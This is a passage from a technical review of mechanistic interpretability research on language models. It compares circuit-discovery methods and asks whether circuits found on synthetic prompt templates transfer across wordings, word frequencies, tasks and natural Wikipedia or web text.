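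$$I(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, $a^k$ is the activation at that point and $M$ is the measure of the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9, so it would rank this activation above one whose true effect is 1. Across new samples of prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

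Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can test every possible template. They treat the templates as one task because a person could apply the same rule to all of them, but different templates can require different computations from the model. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun that determines the verb comes near the beginning, so attention has to carry its number to the last token. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last token. Circuits for these two prompts would probably differ even if the model represented singular and plural the same way in both.

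They also tested whether a circuit found on the first of these prompts works on the second. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and overlap by 0.126. The measure is the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one:

| Run on "The teachers the parent" | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.120 |
| Its own circuit | 0.072 |
| The circuit from the other prompt | −0.224 |

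Wu and colleagues interpret the negative value as a push in the wrong direction, but a circuit that transmitted nothing should also give a negative value. This is because every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the source prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. The circuit clearly failed to transfer on this single pair of prompts, but the result does not show that it did any harm.

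Circuits in weight-sparse transformers also seem to vary with a prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for different templates on two coding tasks, with each circuit containing about 5.2% of the edges. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. In dense models, the overlaps were 0.37 to 0.38 and 0.39 to 0.42, respectively. The overlap between different tasks also rose with sparsity, so the sparser models may just reuse more of their components across tasks.

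### Prompt families in indirect object identification

Two prompts can also activate the same heads for different reasons. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++, which traces why a head attends where it does on a single prompt. It requires neither patching nor a source input. It starts from the head's attention score before the softmax, which it divides into separate channels:

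$$s_{tj} = h_t^\top \Omega\, h_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(h_t^\top u_k)(v_k^\top h_j)$$

The matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $h_t$ and $h_j$ are the states at the receiving position and the position it attends to. Each channel $k$ has a direction $u_k$ on the query side, a direction $v_k$ on the key side and a strength $\sigma_k$. A signal is whatever one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method then works as follows:

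1. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
2. Remove the signals with the largest contributions, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold.
3. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent these signals.

On IOI prompts, the circuits in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. They formed distinct clusters, which Franco and colleagues link to prompt format. The circuit depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, whereas in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes of wording. The same head received systematically different signals in different clusters, so a head can be correctly labelled a "name mover" in every cluster even though different information controls it.

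Translated prompts gave a similar result. Across four languages, the models reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Circuits for related languages tended to be more alike.

To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, then checked whether the description fitted such text better than random text. The descriptions passed this check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The other signals may be noise or have no short description. The method explains where heads attend, but not what they copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also points out that nobody has tested whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from another.

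### Common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes such a test for a different kind of change, using a word-copying task in which only the words vary and the template is fixed. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. The same rule applies to all words, so there is no obvious reason for different words to need different mechanisms.

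The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often the words occur in the Pythia models' training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands. All words were lowercase, and the bands had the same distribution of word lengths. The researchers ran the discovery method ACDC three times per condition on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
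|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the larger models, circuits found on different word-frequency bands shared few edges, but repeated searches within a band overlapped only slightly more. The difference is statistically reliable, so word frequency does influence which edges the search selects. It had little effect on how well the circuits worked, since average accuracy was only about 1 to 3 percentage points lower when they were tested on other bands.

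In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger and including most of the edges that common words needed.

### A shared core

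The researchers then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions' circuits included them. Edges common to all five recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Edges common to at least three closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Most of the circuits' accuracy therefore comes from edges that several of them share, even though few edges appear in all five.

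Another test measured how much accuracy improved when the researchers added a band's own edges to the strict core. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band itself. By the published definition, these edges are unique to one band, but the improvements equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so the test seems to have included edges that several bands share. If so, the high transfer is less surprising. The accuracies in the table above do not depend on this test.

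The researchers also used interchange interventions between bands, replacing the residual stream at the last token with the state from a source prompt whose words came from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the patched model gave the answer to the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and patches within a band did no better. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figures come from the layer where patching worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then the state probably contains the finished answer, so a successful patch is little evidence of how earlier layers found it.

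Word frequency affected how deep in the models the answer appeared. When researchers converted the intermediate states directly into predictions, those predictions settled on common words at 61% to 72% of the models' depth and on rare words at 78% to 90%.

A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits. It kept one sentence pattern and varied how frequent the nouns were. Circuits were only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own noun-frequency band than on others. The two studies used different models and methods, but together they suggest that changing the sentence pattern affects the circuit much more than changing the nouns.

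### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

These results also depend on what researchers leave intact when they test a circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only two of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the base value on those two edges and replaces it on the other 48. Source-level evaluation keeps the base value on all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

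The core of edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 12% to 62% at edge level and 51% to 99% at source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B. In the largest model, the core seemed nearly sufficient for the task at source level, although its edges alone recovered very little.

Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to test which heads matter. It cannot test claims about particular connections, because the score includes the effects of connections that the circuit leaves out. Most circuit studies evaluate heads or whole components, so their scores do not show whether two circuits use the same connections.

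### Would the test notice a real difference?

To check that the test does not always produce high transfer, the researchers repeated it on their six small transformers that use separate components for copying and for a memorised rule.

In these networks, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their size alone. Adding the edges for one rule did not help with the other (transfer was about −6%). The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

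The test could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own band only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models showed an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set activations to zero instead of using source activations, but zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. With average activations in Pythia-1.4B, only 66% of the improvement transferred to other bands, although the difference was not statistically significant.

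The test would also miss bands that use the same edge at different token positions, because these circuits ignore positions.

### Circuits across six tasks

To explain how a model does one task, a circuit should also differ from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard parts of the ARC science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

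For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of these individual circuits $C_i$. They measured consistency as the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they removed circuits and recorded the loss in accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ after they remove the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

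$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, if the score on addition falls by 60 points after removing addition's own circuit and by an average of 58 points after removing another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points. The table shows results for two scoring methods. Relevance patching (RelP) is similar to EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a relevance score passed backwards through the layers.

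| Unit and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits overlapped little between examples, although they were specific to a task. Sparse autoencoder features, tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

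MLP blocks explain much of this pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks perform general computation used in every task. A block can also contain features for many tasks, so two tasks could use the same block but different features.

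The small gap for components may also reflect how much the researchers removed. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit of about 23 components would contain most of them. Setting them to zero would probably disable the model on any task, leaving little room for a gap. Li and Subramani reached the same main conclusions when they used averages instead of zeros, a gentler intervention.

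A few components seemed specific to addition. Removing only the components that addition did not share with another task eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing such components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The scoring method influenced the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A plausible explanation is that each method favours certain kinds of component, so overlap is informative only between circuits from the same method.

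### Why high reuse and low overlap can both be right

The median reuse of 88.6% that Li and Subramani found is not directly comparable with the 18% overlap that Variengien and Winsor found between the components behind different answers in Pythia-2.8b. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they measured different effects. Variengien and Winsor listed only components with a direct effect on the answer, while Li and Subramani ranked components by their total effect, including effects through other components.

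Suppose the same nine components process every prompt and pass their results to a final head that copies the answer, with a different final head for each prompt. Each prompt's circuit then has ten components, nine of which belong to the task's circuit, so reuse is 90%. If only the final head has a direct effect, the same network also has zero overlap in direct effects between any two prompts.

The measures also use different comparisons. In this example, two individual circuits share nine of their eleven distinct components, so their Jaccard overlap is 82%, although reuse is 90%. Variengien and Winsor's source prompts also came from the same task with a different question, which can hide general processing that does not depend on the question. The two results are compatible, but no study has applied both measures to the same prompts, so it remains unclear whether this example describes what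 happens in either study.

### Several mechanisms or interchangeable parts?

When two conditions give different circuits, the model may use a separate mechanism for each. Alternatively, it may use one mechanism with interchangeable parts, from which the search happens to select different ones. Whether two circuits count as the same depends on what researchers compare:

| What has to match | How to test it | What the test can miss |
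|---|---|---|
| The parts | Compare the overlap between conditions with the overlap between repeated searches | Different edges that do the same job, or different signals through the same head |
| The function | Run each circuit on the other condition's prompts | Success that results from the ablation |
| The information | Patch a particular variable from one condition into the other | Different routes by which the model computes the variable |

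For common and rare words, interchangeable parts are the better explanation. The circuits mostly worked on each other's prompts, and repeated searches within one frequency band produced circuits that varied almost as much as those from different bands. Removing a circuit's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, so the model apparently had no complete second route that worked without them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether the model contains several partly independent routes or the search can describe a single route in several equally good ways. Removing several circuits, separately and together, would help to answer this.

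Separate mechanisms for different wordings are more plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The nearly disjoint circuits in subject-verb agreement and the different signals in IOI support this view. But Nainani and colleagues found the same heads at work after changes to the prompt. Variengien and Winsor's request-patching also succeeded between templates, which shows that later layers can use a request from either template, though earlier layers may have produced it differently.

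The most informative test would combine transfer with selective removal. Researchers could find a circuit for each of the two groups of agreement templates, using many prompts, and run both circuits on both groups. They could then remove the edges unique to each circuit, one set at a time. If the mechanisms are separate, each circuit should fail on the other group, and each removal should mainly affect the group that circuit came from. If the parts are interchangeable, both circuits should work on both groups, and neither removal should affect one group much more than the other.

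Such a test would have to work at edge level and compare each circuit with both the full model and the right answer. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a circuit matches the model. Ratios can also mislead, because they become extreme when the full model barely distinguishes between two answers. Suppose the model's effect is 0.01 on one prompt and 0.80 on another, while the circuit's is 0.05 and 0.70. The relative errors are 400% and 12.5%, an average of 206%, although the larger absolute error is on the second prompt. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives an error of 0.06/0.81, or about 7%. The errors here have opposite signs and partly cancel, so researchers would also need to report the error on each prompt.

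## How do synthetic-task findings compare with analyses of natural text?

The transfer tests above use prompts that researchers generated or edited. Ordinary text rarely comes with a matched source input. For example, the Wikipedia phrase "The origins of Imagism are" has no natural counterpart that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

Researchers can write the missing counterpart by hand, but this limits how many sentences they can test. They can also patch from an unrelated sentence if the hypothesis still predicts the result. Mueller and colleagues do this in RAVEL, MIB's set of questions about cities. Half of its source inputs are random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. For example, the base might be "Tokyo is on the continent of" and the source any sentence that mentions Paris. If the features patched at the city's name contain its continent, the model should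 answer "Europe", whatever else the source is about. The main scores average over both kinds of source, so they do not give separate results for the Wikipedia sentences.

Attribution graphs avoid the problem because they need no source input at all.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic. Their method uses a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to predict the output of an MLP block from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many features, of which only a few are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

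$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{(k)}$$

Here $\hat{m}^{(l)}$ is the predicted MLP output in layer $l$, $a^{(k)}$ contains the feature activations in layer $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}$ is the learned matrix that converts those activations into a contribution to $\hat{m}^{(l)}$.

To analyse a prompt, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the model and record which features are active at each token.
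2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, $m^{(l)} - \hat{m}^{(l)}$. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at their values for this prompt. As *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains, this makes the effect of one feature on another linear.
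4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every later feature and on the logits.
5. Remove the weakest connections and interpret the remaining features, mainly by looking at the texts that activate them most.
6. Change some of the features and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

After step 3, a direct effect is an activation multiplied by a fixed weight. In an invented example, a feature for "a later year comes next" receives a total input of 5.0. Another feature with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3.0, the token "11" contributes 1.2, and error terms contribute the remaining 0.8. The graph therefore leaves 16% of this feature's input unexplained.

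The weights depend on the fixed attention patterns, so a graph describes only one prompt. It also cannot show why a head attends to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

The last step is necessary because the transcoder might reach the right output by a different route from the original model. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of a software library for the method, describes tools for such interventions. Anthropic's announcement of the library, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the graphs only "partially" reveal the model's steps. According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of reading notes, the graphs give satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts.

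Attribution graphs use features learned from ordinary text, but researchers can build a graph for any prompt, including a templated one, so an attribution graph is not necessarily an analysis of natural text.

### Grouping prompts by the circuits they evoke

A collection of ordinary text also mixes many tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied what happens when researchers search for one circuit in such a mixture. Most discovery methods score each edge on each prompt, then average the scores over the dataset. The average does not show whether different prompts depend on different edges.

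Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and looked for a single circuit. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the entity-binding task, the model has to predict which object is in a given box.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
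| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding works on both tasks, although the circuit found on each task alone doesn't work on the other. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. A circuit that is highly faithful on a large sample of text could therefore be a collection of separate mechanisms.

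The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

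These counts may exaggerate how often mechanisms differ. Even a small loss in faithfulness counted as a failed transfer if it was larger than the noise from resampling the test prompts. That noise estimate also does not account for differences between repeated searches for the same circuit.

To separate mechanisms without labels, Rai and colleagues add a grouping step before the search:

1. Calculate the score of every edge on each prompt.
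2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Reduce these long lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis.
4. Group similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering method.
5. Find a separate circuit for each group.

This worked well when the dataset contained different tasks, since each group then contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, it divided a mixture of indirect object identification and repeated-sequence prompts into seven groups, four for the first task and three for the second.

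Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, at least 87% of prompts were in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits for these groups clearly specialised in different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the method produced too many when the number was chosen automatically.

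All of these tests used controlled tasks, and the scores still required source prompts. The method is therefore a plausible way to analyse mixed text, but the study does not show that it works on text without known tasks. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that researchers have to interpret and test.

### Colour questions and science questions

MIB allows a more direct comparison between synthetic and natural tasks because its synthetic colour questions and the science questions from ARC both have four lettered options. Mueller and colleagues tested the same methods on both sets of questions in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

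The first table shows how far the circuits deviate from the full model, measured by the circuit-model distance (0 is best). The row for whole components uses the same approximation as EAP but scores components instead of edges.

| Method | Colours, Gemma-2 | Easy science, Gemma-2 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
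| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Whole components | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In Gemma-2, all three edge-based methods did slightly better on the science questions. In Llama-3.1, scores on the colour questions poorly predicted which methods would work on the science ones. EAP-IG-activations and EAP-IG-inputs scored almost the same on the colour questions, but EAP-IG-activations did much worse on the science ones. Circuits of whole components were barely better than random circuits on the science questions.

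The second table shows the average interchange intervention accuracy for the two variables in the causal model, which are the position of the correct option and its letter. Each cell gives the percentage score on colour questions, then on easy science questions.

| Method | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 / 76 | 77 / 74 | 95 / 88 | 94 / 88 |
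| Mask over neurons | 63 / 63 | 66 / 69 | 84 / 82 | 86 / 85 |
| Mask over principal components | 52 / 64 | 53 / 72 | 57 / 78 | 65 / 84 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 51 / 54 | 58 / 55 | 73 / 70 | 80 / 74 |
| Full vector | 44 / 43 | 46 / 47 | 61 / 63 | 77 / 68 |

Scores for the position differ by at most three points between the two kinds of question, except with principal components. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 colour questions are too few to calculate good principal components. If so, the large differences in that row come from the size of the dataset rather than the kind of question.

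The similar scores suggest that both models select an option in much the same way on both kinds of question. They do not show that the models work out the answers in the same way, because the causal model starts from the position of the right option and does not describe how the network finds it. The tasks differ most at that step, since the answer to a colour question is in the prompt, while a science question requires knowledge, which the source prompts do not vary.

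Different components could also produce similar scores, since Mueller and colleagues found circuits and trained alignments separately for each dataset. A stronger test would apply the directions that DAS learned on colour questions, unchanged, to science questions. Neither dataset shows how a model handles a science question asked without four answer options.

### A syntactic circuit tested on Wikipedia sentences

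*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single circuit in Pythia-1b handles subject-verb agreement in both templates and natural sentences. The study used pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" (followed by "is") and "The guards near the doctors" (followed by "are").

They selected 21 candidate neurons, mostly by relevance patching, and removed three that had little effect. The final circuit has 18 neurons and attention head 13.7. Ten neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries this information to the last token, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the logits of the verb forms.

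To evaluate the circuit, Yao and colleagues measure the agreement gap $G$, the average log probability of the base's correct verb minus that of the source's correct verb. Sufficiency measures how far patching the circuit moves this gap from its value in the base run towards its value in the source run:

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

$G^b$ and $G^s$ are the gaps on the ordinary base and source prompts, and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ is the gap on the base prompt after the circuit's activations are replaced with those from the source prompt. On the original template, these values are 3.48, −3.48 and −2.29, so sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the circuit's activations are set to their averages.

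| Prompts | Example | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 83% | 78% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% | 86% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% | 76% |
| Subject only | The guard | 78% | 67% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 82% | 73% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% | – |

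The circuit worked about as well on 80 Wikipedia sentences as on the template. It also worked with new subjects (82%), new verbs (85%), and added adjectives or introductory phrases (81% to 88%). But with an adverb before the verb, the patched model still preferred the base's verb form, with a gap of 0.56. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. They propose keeping the rest of the circuit and looking for other neurons that take over when an adverb precedes the verb.

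The Wikipedia test only partly shows how the circuit handles natural text. Yao and colleagues wrote the source sentences by hand, changed past-tense verbs to the present, and used only subjects and verbs that are single tokens. All 80 sentences begin with "The" and the subject noun, and most continue with a prepositional phrase, as in the original template. None has an adverb like "often" directly before the verb, so the test could not have detected the circuit's main failure. It shows that the circuit works with much more varied vocabulary and longer phrases, but provides less evidence about other sentence structures.

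Yao and colleagues tested sufficiency by patching the circuit while the rest of the model ran normally, whereas a faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit. This difference may help explain why their circuit transferred between templates even though Wu and colleagues found nearly separate circuits for different agreement templates in GPT-2 small.

Another possible reason is that circuits that share few edges can still do each other's tasks. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little, yet they did better on each other's tasks than on tasks that involve reasoning or factual knowledge.

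### Greater-Than: neurons and learned features

For the mechanism behind one task, Greater-Than, we can compare a study based on synthetic prompts with one based on features learned from ordinary text. The synthetic prompts follow a template, such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien used many prompts from this template to find neurons in GPT-2 small that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

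*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the same task with attribution graphs. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text. They used a single prompt, the one about 1711, to select influential features, then ran about 100 versions of it with different starting years to find out what the features do.

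For each feature $f$ in layer $\ell$ and each possible completion $t$, they calculated

$$\text{attribution}(f, t) = \Big\langle \sum_{i \ge \ell} a_f\, W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to i},\; W^U_t \Big\rangle$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation and $W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to i}$ is the vector that it contributes to layer $i$ when its activation is 1. The vector $W^U_t$ converts the final state into the logit of $t$. A positive result means that the feature directly promotes the completion, and a negative one that it suppresses it.

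The two studies broadly agree. Both found units in the MLP blocks that favour later years, and the attribution graph shows information flowing from the starting year to the last token. This agreement is partly due to the choice of method and task, since transcoders describe MLP blocks and Goodfire chose the task because it relies on them.

Many of the transcoder features depend less on the starting year than the neurons do, or respond to only a few years. The table compares the features' effects on the template with the web text that activates them most.

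| Feature | Effect on the template | Web text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Promotes years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year | Later years in passages with many dates |
| 407684 | Promotes years above about 15 | Positions before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
| 349410 | Promotes years around 11, but only if the starting year is 11 | Positions before numbers under 30 |
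| 402486 | Promotes early years if the starting year is below 27 | Positions before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Promotes even numbers after odd starting years | Positions before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons" |

Web text suggests that some features have wider uses than the task would reveal. For example, feature 399423 also responds to contrasts between words, which a template about years could not have shown. But results on the template also correct some impressions from web text. In web text, feature 425104 seems to pick out the later of several years, yet its effect on the template hardly depends on the starting year.

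Goodfire's researchers could not explain these discrepancies. They point out that their calculation considers each feature separately, while the model combines them. Using a single prompt may also have favoured features specific to 1711. They selected the clearest examples by hand and reported no interventions on individual features, so the role of the more surprising ones remains uncertain.

### Control and coverage

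Controlled prompts are most useful when two properties usually occur together in ordinary text. For example, a feature that is active before large numbers might respond to their size or to their being larger than an earlier number. If most texts that activate the feature have both properties, they cannot show which one matters. Researchers can test which property the feature responds to by changing only the starting year in a prompt. With fixed datasets such as MIB's, others can repeat a test on the same pairs of prompts.

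The main objection to synthetic tasks is that researchers vary only the properties they think of, and the mechanism may depend on something that stays the same. Yao and colleagues could have tested thousands of sentences from their original template without discovering that an adverb matters. Mueller and colleagues warn that if researchers keep studying the same tasks, their methods may improve only on a narrow range of inputs.

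Defenders of synthetic tasks can reply that researchers can extend a template whenever they suspect such a dependence. A modified template revealed the problem with adverbs, which did not show up in the natural sentences. A random sample of text may contain so few examples of an unusual construction that an average over the sample would hide them.

The strongest argument for natural text is that a correct description of a component on one task may cover only a small part of what it does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the standard explanation of induction heads accounted for less than a third of the heads' effect on web text. Tests on repeated sequences alone would not have revealed this gap. Natural text also contains combinations that researchers would not think to put in a template, and is closer to what people use language models for.

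However, an unexpected pattern in natural text may come from the method rather than the model. Goodfire's best transcoder had a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means that replacing all MLP blocks with it changed the most probable next token in about two-fifths of cases. The local replacement model avoids this by adding error terms, but those terms have no interpretation. Clustering can also produce misleading patterns, because it returns groups even if the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

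### A combined procedure

The two approaches can correct each other's weaknesses if researchers use them in sequence:

1. **Find a hypothesis in natural text.** Researchers look for features or groups of prompts that seem to share a mechanism, then state what the component takes as input and what it outputs.
2. **Test it on a synthetic task family.** They vary the proposed input separately from everything that usually occurs with it, and predict the result of each intervention in advance.
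3. **Check it on held-out natural text.** They apply the same components, without further training or selection, to text that played no part in the first two steps. They report results separately for different constructions, including rare ones.

For the last step, researchers should not choose only texts that strongly activate a feature, because these can show what the feature responds to but not how often it stays inactive when the hypothesis predicts a response. They also need to decide in advance which sentences the hypothesis covers, so that they cannot exclude failures afterwards.

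Several studies have followed parts of this procedure:

| Study | Origin of the hypothesis | Controlled test | Test on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | A head known from indirect object identification | Disabling the name movers | Share of the head's effect explained on web text |
| Goodfire | Features learned from web text and one template prompt | About 100 starting years, without interventions | Texts that activate the features most |
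| Yao and colleagues | One agreement template | Other templates, new words and added phrases | 80 Wikipedia sentences with handwritten sources |

Yao and colleagues come closest to the last two steps, but their hypothesis came from a template. Goodfire's study starts with features from natural text but does not test the resulting descriptions on a separate sample. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post about attribution graphs, describes a similar combination. It uses additional prompts to interpret features in Gemma-2-2B, but it covers only short factual prompts, and its planned interventions had not yet been run when the post was written.

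The failure with adverbs would be a good case for the full procedure. Researchers could collect natural sentences with an adverb before the verb and use attribution to find neurons that might replace those at the last token. The version of relevance patching that Yao and colleagues used would suit this step because it needs only the two verb forms to compare, not a source sentence. Researchers could then write new templates that vary the adverb, the subject's number and the preceding noun independently. If the extended circuit worked on these templates, they could test it on a new sample of natural sentences with and without adverbs.
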